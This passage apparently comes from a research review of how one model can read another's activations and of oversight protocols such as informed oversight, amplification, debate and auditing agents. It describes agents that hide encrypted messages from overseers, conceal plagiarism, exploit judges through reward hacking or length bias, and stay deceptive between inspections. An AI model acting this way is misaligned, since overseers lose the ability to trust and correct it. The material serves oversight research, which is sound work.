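| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
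| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

None of the reporters saw the text that a vector came from, so they all had the same strong incentive to read the vector. The differences between them come from how well they could read vectors and how they were set up.

The 70B model explained Llama 3.1 8B less well than Llama 3.1 8B explained itself, despite having almost nine times as many parameters. Much of the problem was the projection between the two models, which started out random. Pre-training it to map the small model's activations onto the large model's raised the score on held-out features by about 10 points and nearly tripled the score on full activations. The random start was a particular disadvantage because the researchers trained the 70B model and its projection only through low-rank updates, which can change a matrix in only a limited number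 of directions. Qwen3-8B also started with a random projection, but the researchers could adjust all of its weights. The 70B model's score of 63.9 is therefore weak evidence of what a reporter that size could learn with a better projection.

With the pre-trained projection, the large model came within about 2 points of the small one on held-out features, and their correlation scores were nearly equal, at 45.2 and 45.1. The gap reappeared on full activations, which none of the reporters had trained on. The 70B model did worse on these than an untrained Llama 3.1 8B, and worse than copying the label of the most similar training feature. So a larger reporter can learn the vectors it trains on, but seems to generalise less well to others. The small model probably has an advantage because its own layers already process such activations.

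The reporter more similar to the model it read also needed less training data. Trained on 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final judged score on held-out features, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its final score, which was lower.

The researchers conclude that similar activations predict good explanations. Their correlation is based on only a few models, two of which are closely related to the model they explain. They also compared Qwen's activations with Llama's directly, without mapping one set of coordinates onto the other, so the 0.1% similarity doesn't show that the models represent different things. Qwen's score of 70.3 suggests that training can overcome much of the difference.

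Capability mattered more when the researchers repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B. As reporters, Gemma 2 9B itself scored 43.5 on held-out features, its instruction-tuned version 57.1, and Llama 3.1 8B 34.5. Instruction tuning makes the reporter slightly different from the model it reads, but here its benefit outweighed the harm from the mismatch.

The labels contained many mistakes, but on held-out features, descriptions by the Llama 3.1 8B reporter predicted the true activation patterns slightly better than the labels did, with a correlation of 45.1 against 43.3. A reporter can apparently improve on its labels when the labels' errors are hard to predict, as in the weak-to-strong experiments.

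Every reporter in these tests was about as large as the model it explained, or larger. The results therefore show that extra capability does not make up for a poor connection, but they do not show how much a weaker reporter could read.

### When sharing the weights matters more than reading

Some of a model's advantage in explaining itself has little to do with its activations. In the replacement task, the researchers ran a model on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", with a list of possible answers, and inserted an activation from the same prompt about Rome. The reporter saw the original prompt and the inserted activation and had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. They also trained versions of the reporter that did not receive the activation. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were completely correct.

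| Model whose output the reporter predicts | Same model as reporter | Same model, no activation | Other model as reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |

Here the "other model" is Llama for Qwen and Qwen for Llama. Removing the activation lowered performance by 3 to 4 points, while using the other model as the reporter lowered it by 7 to 10. A reporter with the same weights as the model did better without the activation than a reporter with different weights did with it. The first reporter could presumably predict much of the model's behaviour from the prompt because it would behave in much the same way.

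This is clearer when the task is to predict the effect of removing part of the input, because the reporter receives no activations. The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question and asked the reporter how the answer would change without it. Qwen3-8B was completely right about itself 83.4% of the time, while Llama was completely right about Qwen 58.1% of the time. For predictions about Llama, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen scored 56.7%. The researchers call the advantage of self-explanation "privileged access", but in these cases a copy of the model would have it without seeing any of the original's states, while a separate, weaker reporter would not.

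### Small models that read larger ones

Few experiments have a clearly weaker model read a stronger one. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* has the broadest set. It uses a trained adapter to turn one activation into several vectors that the reporter can take in as words, so a large activation doesn't have to fit into a single small vector. The researchers first trained the adapter to help the reporter reconstruct the input text, then trained both on about 950,000 questions and answers.

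A Qwen3 reporter with 4 billion parameters could read models with 8, 12 and 34 billion. On a measure of how close its answers were in meaning to the correct ones, it averaged 0.377 on Yi 1.5 34B, 0.369 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.355 on Gemma 3 12B. It did best on the largest model, so larger models are not necessarily harder to read.

The researchers also kept the activations from Llama 3.1 8B fixed and changed the size of the Qwen reporter:

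| Reporter | Validation loss | Similarity to the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 1.917 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 1.639 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 1.563 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 1.505 | 0.388 |

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better than Llama itself, which scored 0.379 when it read its own activations in the same way. With a flexible adapter and enough training, capability can apparently make up for a lack of similarity. Much of the skill also transfers. When the researchers reused a 4-billion-parameter reporter trained on a Qwen model and trained only a new adapter for Llama, the score was 0.346, compared with 0.369 for full training.

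Reporters from a different model family recovered specific details less accurately than a model reading its own activations, but they were often about as good at classifying or summarising a text. Even when Qwen3 4B read its own activations, judges found that the details in only 24 to 30% of its factual answers had at least partial support in the source.

These tests show that small models can recover text from larger ones, but not that they can recover what only the larger model worked out. The texts had at most 64 tokens and contained the answers. The reporter was not given the texts, so it had a strong incentive to use text inversion, which the first stage of training taught it directly.

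In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) looked for information specific to a larger model by training a natural language autoencoder on Qwen3 1.7B and using it, unchanged, to read Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. One affine map converted a large model's activation into the small model's coordinates, and another converted the reconstruction back. The table gives the share of variance explained in the large models' activations.

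| What the reconstruction starts from | 8B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| The large model's activation, through a description | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| The small model's own activation on the same text, through a description | 0.318 | 0.374 |
| The large model's activation, through the maps only | 0.584 | 0.686 |

Reading the large model instead of the small one improved the reconstruction by less than 0.02. The small model could therefore also get almost everything useful in the descriptions from the text. The maps kept much more information than the descriptions, so most of the loss occurred when the autoencoder turned the activation into words and back.

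Vitenko then examined about 964 points in reasoning transcripts where the small and large models differed in how likely they were to start doubting their work. If the descriptions reflected the larger model's state, they should mention doubt more often when that model was more likely to doubt. The correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B model, depending on how Vitenko scored the descriptions. When measured directly from the mapped activations, without any text, the correlation was 0.38 for the 8B model and 0.17 for the 30B model. Some of the larger model's own information had therefore reached the small reporter, but the descriptions left part of it out.

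A small reporter may still be able to describe such information. The autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct the small model's activations, so it was never rewarded for reporting how a larger model differed. Training it on the larger model's activations would test this.

Neither set of experiments measures how much the states help a small reporter that already has the full text, on questions that only the larger model can answer. Ramesh and Li came closer when they gave two Llama models the same question, but they did not train the smaller model to read activations. A direct test would train reporters of several sizes, each with and without the states, on questions where a probe or a self-reading reporter shows that the answer is available.

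### Reading a description instead of the states

A weaker model doesn't have to interpret a strong model's activations itself if a natural language autoencoder first describes them in text. The autoencoder can be a copy of the strong model. The weaker model still has to understand the descriptions and pick out what matters.

Researchers tried this in July 2026 with monitors that looked for *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in a task's grading instead of doing the task. The monitors had 7 to 27 billion parameters and read transcripts of coding agents. An autoencoder described each monitor's activations at eight evenly spaced points, and a much smaller model of half a billion parameters then judged the transcript from those descriptions alone. This small model did little or no better than chance. On 200 transcripts from one dataset, larger readers of up to 7 billion parameters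 recovered more from the descriptions.

The descriptions did contain useful information. On the same dataset, a word-count classifier trained on labelled examples detected reward hacking better than the monitor's stated verdict did. Such a classifier captures far less of a text's meaning than even a small language model, but it had learned from the examples which words mattered. The small reader had not been trained for the task, so its failure does not show that it was too weak to learn it.

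Many descriptions also came from activations at ordinary points in a transcript, and these mostly gave the format of the nearby text, such as command-line output. They could be almost identical for a cheating agent and an honest one. The researchers got better results when they asked the monitor whether the agent had cheated and then read its activation at the answer. Even so, a classifier that read the monitor's written reasoning usually did better than one that read the descriptions, though each caught some cases the other missed.

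The activations in this experiment came from the monitor, not from the agent that wrote the transcript. They could reveal suspicions that the monitor had not stated, but not what the agent had been thinking. To get a description of the agent's thinking, the weaker model would need an autoencoder trained on the agent's own activations.

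## Oversight protocols built around access

An overseer may want to read a model's internal states to decide how to reward it. In 2016, Paul Christiano described an obstacle to this kind of training, the *informed oversight problem*. He framed it as a game in which an agent, A, produces an action $y$, and an overseer, B, gives A a reward $B(y)$. Training makes A better at earning rewards, but the developers care about the action's true value, $U(y)$. A corresponds to the strong model because it is the one whose states B might read, but here Christiano assumes that B is more capable.

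According to *Informed oversight*, the game works if B's reward is an efficient estimate of the true value relative to A. Roughly, nothing that A knows should let it predict B's errors:

$$\mathbb E\big[B(y)-U(y)\mid \text{what A knows}\big]=0\quad\text{for every action } y$$

If B meets this condition, A does as well as it can by the developers' standard whenever it maximises its reward. B may not meet the condition even if it is more capable than A, because A may have thoughts that B never has while choosing an action.

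Taylor et al. (2016) illustrate this with a system that writes novels. The system could copy an existing novel and reword it so that a text search finds nothing. A person who compared the two books would notice, but would first have to find the original. Copying a book takes much less work than finding the source of a copy, so a simple system can deceive a cleverer overseer.

In another of their examples, A draws pictures of cats and may hide a message in the lowest-order bits, which would otherwise be random. If A encrypts the message with the recipient's public key, B cannot effectively tell it from random bits without the private key. But A's activations might contain the message before encryption. Suppose half the pictures contain messages, and the developers hold the private key during training, so they can label every picture. A reporter that sees only the pictures cannot get its loss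 below about 0.69 nats, while one that finds the message in the activations could get close to zero.

Access to A's internal states helps less when those states don't record where something came from. If A copies a painting in its input, its attention may reveal which one. If A memorised the painting during training, its activations may contain the image but no sign that it is a copy.

### Rewarding A for explaining itself

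A could also produce an explanation $z$ along with its action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, discusses Christiano's suggestion of rewarding A for B's evaluation plus the informativeness of the explanation. With a weight $\lambda$ on informativeness $I$, the reward is

$$R=B(y,z)+\lambda\,I(z)$$

Unfortunately, a good explanation sometimes lowers B's evaluation. The invented scores below are for an essay that A may write or copy.

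| What A does | B's score | Informativeness | Reward if λ = 0.5 | Reward if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Copies an essay and hides the source | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copies an essay and names the source | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.50 |

A earns most by copying and keeping quiet if the weight is below about 1.14, and by copying and confessing if it is higher. No weight makes the original essay the best choice. If the original scored 0.85 instead of 0.6, any weight between 0.5 and 1.25 would, but this range differs from case to case, and the developers have to choose a weight without knowing which essays are copies. A comment under *Informed oversight* raises the same objection, that an agent which also picks the action will pick actions that are rich in information.

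Taylor et al. add that nobody knows what form the explanation should take. A list of sources would expose plagiarism, but not a hidden message or an offence that the developers hadn't thought of.

Saunders proposes that B should remember earlier explanations and reward only new information. The first time A presents a disguised copy and explains the trick, it gets a high reward for both the copy and the explanation. After that, B recognises the trick and gives further copies that use it a low score. Each action is a separate episode, so A gains nothing by holding an explanation back. The proposal works only if an explanation helps B to recognise a whole class of similar actions. It also makes training harder, because A gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once. A may also learn to use a trick before it can explain it.

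### A separate explainer

The two rewards no longer conflict if a separate model, C, writes the explanation and is rewarded only for informing B. Exposing A does not reduce C's reward, and C can be given access to A's internal states.

Suppose A has copied from a library of 10,000 books and C has time to check 100. Without A's activations, C finds the source 1% of the time. If the activations indicate which book A used, C can go straight to it, and B can confirm the match by comparing the texts. C therefore has a reason to read the activations even if nobody has labelled any essays. This depends on B being able to check what C reports. C can't give a comparably short proof that an essay is original, so when C reports nothing, B can trust that the essay is original only as far as C's past success rate warrants.

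Copying can be the worse choice for A even if C misses some copies. With the scores above, an undetected copy scores 0.9, a detected one 0.1 and an original essay 0.6. If C detects a share $c$ of all copies, copying scores $0.9-0.8c$ on average, so A does better by writing its own essay when C detects more than 37.5% of copies.

A and C can also be two heads of one network, with the gradients split between them. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the shared layers, $\theta_y$ those of the head that chooses the action and $\theta_z$ those of the head that explains it. Training then follows

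$$\nabla_{\theta,\theta_y}\,\mathbb E\big[B(y,z)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\nabla_{\theta_z}\,\mathbb E\big[I(z)\big]$$

B's score trains only the shared layers and the action head, and informativeness trains only the explaining head. The developers no longer need to choose $\lambda$, and the explaining head receives the same activations as the action head. But the explaining head's errors never change the layers that produce those activations, so it can only learn to use whatever activations those layers produce.

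If C detects too few copies, B can raise the penalty. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders suggests making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. If B compares each essay with 10 random books out of 10,000, it detects a copy 0.1% of the time. If the reward is 1 for an undetected copy and −1,000 for a detected one, the average reward for copying is slightly below zero. B could check A's internal states in the same way, by inspecting a few random locations in a record of A's memory.

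Saunders assumes that A correctly understands these rewards. An agent that learns by trial and error could copy 1,000 essays and still have a 37% chance of never being penalised. Large penalties also make an uncertain agent too cautious. It might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare to reduce the risk of accidentally repeating an existing book.

### A toy model of concealment

Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes a small experiment in which developers could observe the problem. The agent must produce a version of its data that hides one sensitive variable while staying as close as possible to the original. The overseer receives a whole batch of censored data and the variable's true values for half of the batch, then tries to predict the values for the other half. The agent's reward increases as the overseer's predictions get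 worse.

The agent also earns a reward for hiding the sensitive variable in the censored data so that its own decoding network can recover it. Saunders expects the agent to find an encoding that is easy for this network to read but hard for the overseer to read.

In this game, the agent's explanation is a copy of the decoding network, which it gives to the overseer. With an exact copy, the overseer could run the network and see how much the agent had concealed. The agent chooses how much random noise to add to the copy's weights, so the developers can record its honesty as a number. It has every reason to add noise, because the overseer would have every reason to use an accurate copy. The setup is much simpler than reading a language model because the network that decodes the secret is separate and the overseer knows what it is for.

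### Amplification

Amplification builds a stronger overseer from a weaker one. A human answers questions with the help of a model M, for example by splitting a hard question into easier ones and giving those to copies of M. Hubinger (2020) calls this team Amp(M) in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. In *imitative amplification*, developers train M to reproduce the team's answers, form a new team with the improved M, and repeat.

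Suppose a team judges another model's plans and can see that model's activations. As with other answers that M learns to copy, training rewards M for using the activations only if they changed the team's verdicts in ways that the plan's text does not predict. If the team finds the activations tedious and judges from the text, training does not reward M for using them, even if M receives them at every step.

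What the team learns from the activations can also be lost over repeated rounds. If M in each round reproduces 90% of the remaining verdicts that the activations had changed, and later teams rely on M instead of inspecting the activations again, 59% of those verdicts remain after five rounds. To prevent this, each new team has to inspect the activations itself.

Hubinger proposes that the team inspect M itself. Whenever M's training target changes, Amp(M) uses *transparency tools*, which examine a network's internals, to look for signs of deception or other catastrophic behaviour. M learns to help with this only if its training questions include some about inspection. The team is always at least as capable as any target M was trained to imitate. However, M could become more capable than its target by finding a more efficient way to compute the same answers, and deception may be easier to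 hide than to detect.

A variant called *approval-based amplification* trains M to maximise the team's approval instead of copying its answers. M can then be rewarded for reading activations even if the team would never have read them, as long as the human recognises a good finding once M presents it. Hubinger points out that M is also rewarded for bad ideas that sound good, especially if their flaws take a long time to appear.

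### Debate

In AI safety via debate, two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, and each tries to win. Hubinger's version also lets each debater question earlier versions of its opponent and inspect their internal states with transparency tools. If a debater finds evidence in its opponent's activations that the opponent is deceiving the judge, it can present that evidence and win.

A debater has a more direct reason to read another model's states than a model that copies a team's answers, because nobody has to have read them first. But the size of the incentive depends on the judge. Suppose that reading the opponent's activations turns up real evidence in a share $q$ of debates. Real evidence persuades the judge with probability $a$, and invented evidence does so with probability $b$. A debater that never reads can always invent evidence and wins with probability $b$. One that reads,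 and invents evidence only when it finds none, wins with probability $qa+(1-q)b$. Reading therefore raises its chance of winning by

$$q(a-b)$$

If 1% of debates contain something to find, and the judge accepts 90% of real evidence and 30% of invented evidence, the gain is 0.6 percentage points. Reliably telling the two strategies apart by their win rates would take about 47,000 debates with each. A judge that cannot check claims about activations at all accepts real and invented evidence at the same rate ($a = b$), so the gain is zero.

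In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the level of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a smaller model with fixed weights acts as judge, voting eight times on whether the final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in favour, and Bob gets the rest. In a comparison run without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to exploit the judge. With Bob, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

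Bob saw only the question and Alice's visible solution. Neither Bob nor the judge saw Alice's private reasoning or activations, so the experiment shows what debate can do about flaws in the visible text. Because the same network played both roles, Bob could guess how Alice had reasoned from how it would solve the problem itself, an advantage an outside critic would lack.

The experiment also shows how easily invented evidence can become as persuasive as real evidence. In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of up to 150 words. They note that such limits prevent the critic from explaining points with enough nuance. This could be a serious problem for evidence from activations, which takes more explaining than an arithmetic error.

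Hubinger raises two further difficulties. The second debater has to defend an answer it thinks is less likely, so its internal states may show it arguing against its own beliefs even when it follows the rules. Debaters also need to learn that inspecting a model can win debates, how to inspect one, and what bad behaviour looks like. To practise catching deception, they seem to need deceptive opponents, which the developers are trying not to create.

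### Joint training

In the split network above, the explainer's errors never reach the shared layers. Joint training lets them through, so that the strong model's states serve the overseer as well as the task. Hubinger's version is called *relaxed adversarial training*. It adds the team's own estimate of the danger to M's loss:

$$\mathcal L(M)=\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}(M)+\lambda\,\Pr\nolimits_{\text{Amp}(M)}(\text{catastrophe})$$

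If the team can't tell whether M is safe because M's activations are hard to read, the team's estimate of the danger stays high. M can lower the loss by becoming easier to understand. Joint training therefore addresses a reporter's lack of ability as well as its lack of incentive, because it can make the activations easier for a weak reader to decode.

A penalty at every step could also steer M away from deception before it develops. With periodic inspections, M could become deceptive between two of them, and the team would then have to catch a model that may already be trying to hide its deception. Hubinger suggests that the team could check for a simpler property that rules deception out, such as *myopia*, which here means that a model chooses each output by a fixed standard rather than by its consequences.

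The main objection is that rewarding the strong model through the reporter can also change what its states reveal.

Even if joint training works on the training questions, the resulting openness may not last. In 25 interviews for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, experts disagreed about whether a model trained to support oversight, for example by being honest, would still do so in real use. They also disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their internal states will replace those that reason in text. If that happens, overseers will lose written reasoning, one of their best sources of evidence, and will depend more on activations.

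### Auditing agents that follow instructions

Developers can prompt a capable model to investigate another model and give it tools that read the other model's activations. The investigator uses the tools because it was prompted to, so no training loss has to reward it for using them. But the tools are often trained reporters themselves, and their training determined what they report.

In Anthropic's audit with natural language autoencoders, the auditor found the hidden motivation several times as often with the autoencoders' descriptions as without them, but it still failed in most attempts.

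The Activation Difference Lens, from October 2025, gives an agent readings of how fine-tuning has changed a model's activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an agent with these readings did much better than one that could only question the models. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves a difference across many contexts, so this agent had an easier target than an auditor looking for one thought in one conversation.

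Access did not help the agent that had to predict the effect of a changed prompt. An agent instructed to use a tool will open it, but its conclusion may not depend on the output. Testers could check whether it does by secretly giving some agents readings from an unrelated model. If those agents succeed as often as agents with the real readings, the real readings made no difference.

Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes a general objective for training models to oversee other models. These auditors would answer questions such as whether a model has an objective it would not disclose, or whether its written reasoning only justifies an answer it had already reached. Training on such questions could make an auditor more skilful than prompting could. But the original problem would return, because the auditor would learn to read activations only where that lowers its loss.

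### When training does not find the incentive

The incentives in debate and joint training describe what the best possible players would do. But real training may stop far from any *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

The best-studied case is *prover-estimator debate*, which is designed to prevent a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in an argument too complicated for its opponent to refute. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it judges to be most wrong, and the process repeats on that claim until the debate reaches one that a judge can check.

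*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves what would follow if training reaches a *Stackelberg* equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. If the conclusion does not depend on any small part of the evidence, and the prover makes only claims that it can settle, its answer is correct with probability at least $1-5\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error allowance. If the prover has no suitable way to split the claim, its average reward stays below a known threshold, so developers can tell from the reward whether training has succeeded.

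Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such debaters. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long passages. More capable language models acted as the final judge. After every round of debates, the researchers adjusted the estimator to make its probabilities more accurate, and after every fifth round they updated the prover with reinforcement learning.

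Neither player learned much. In the main runs, which used the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50%. The larger models did no better. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives at equilibrium do not automatically turn into strategies that gradient-based training can learn.

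They regard the failure as structural and not just a matter of scale, but their results leave this open. The prover barely changed from its starting model, and 100 rounds with an update after every fifth would have given it only about 20 updates. The debates were also short, and the judge's verdicts were noisy. The experiment shows how hard it is to get this kind of training started, but not what longer training would produce. It also does not contradict the theorem, under which low prover rewards indicate that training has not succeeded.

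Theory offers little help with the learning itself, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds very little earlier work on it. In the models it reviews, debaters can look up the best response in a fixed table of payoffs, so they never have to learn how the judge decides. These models also assume that the answer at equilibrium is correct. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a stronger guarantee based on strategies that are best whatever the opponent does. Debaters therefore don't need to predict their opponent, but training still has to find the strategy.

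Learning to read activations would probably be harder than learning to argue, because a debater that cannot yet decode its opponent's states gets no reward for its first attempts. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic rewarded using correct labels was slow to learn to write convincing critiques, even of visible solutions. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy and too hard to change. Developers could first train the debater on tasks that require reading activations, such as naming a hidden instruction, before letting it debate.

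### Which protocols have been tried

Only the prompted auditing agents have had access to internal states in tests of the whole protocol.

| Protocol | What exists so far |
|---|---|
| Separate explainer | Trained reporters that read a fixed model; rewarding that model through them is a proposal |
| Saunders's toy model and random memory checks | Proposals |
| Amplification with inspection of internal states | A proposal; the closest experiments train reporters to copy the results of an interpretability procedure |
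| Debate with access to the opponent's states | A proposal; in text-only debates, Kenton and colleagues' training worked and Guan and Hou's did not |
| Joint training | A proposal in Hubinger's overview; the adapter of Dietz and colleagues shares the strong model's network but is off while that model answers |
| Prompted auditing agents | Tests with internal readings, which helped to find hidden motives and the effects of fine-tuning but not to predict the effect of a changed prompt |

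The setup of Kenton and colleagues would suit a first test of debate with access. Alice and Bob share the same weights, so Bob could receive Alice's activations without a map between two sets of coordinates. All critics would see the same text, but some would get the activations from Alice's actual solution and others would get activations from an unrelated problem. If the judge's verdicts were more accurate with the first group, those critics would have found something useful in the activations and conveyed it to the judge. The researchers would need solutions that leave out important steps, because a critic can find most errors in a complete solution by reading it.
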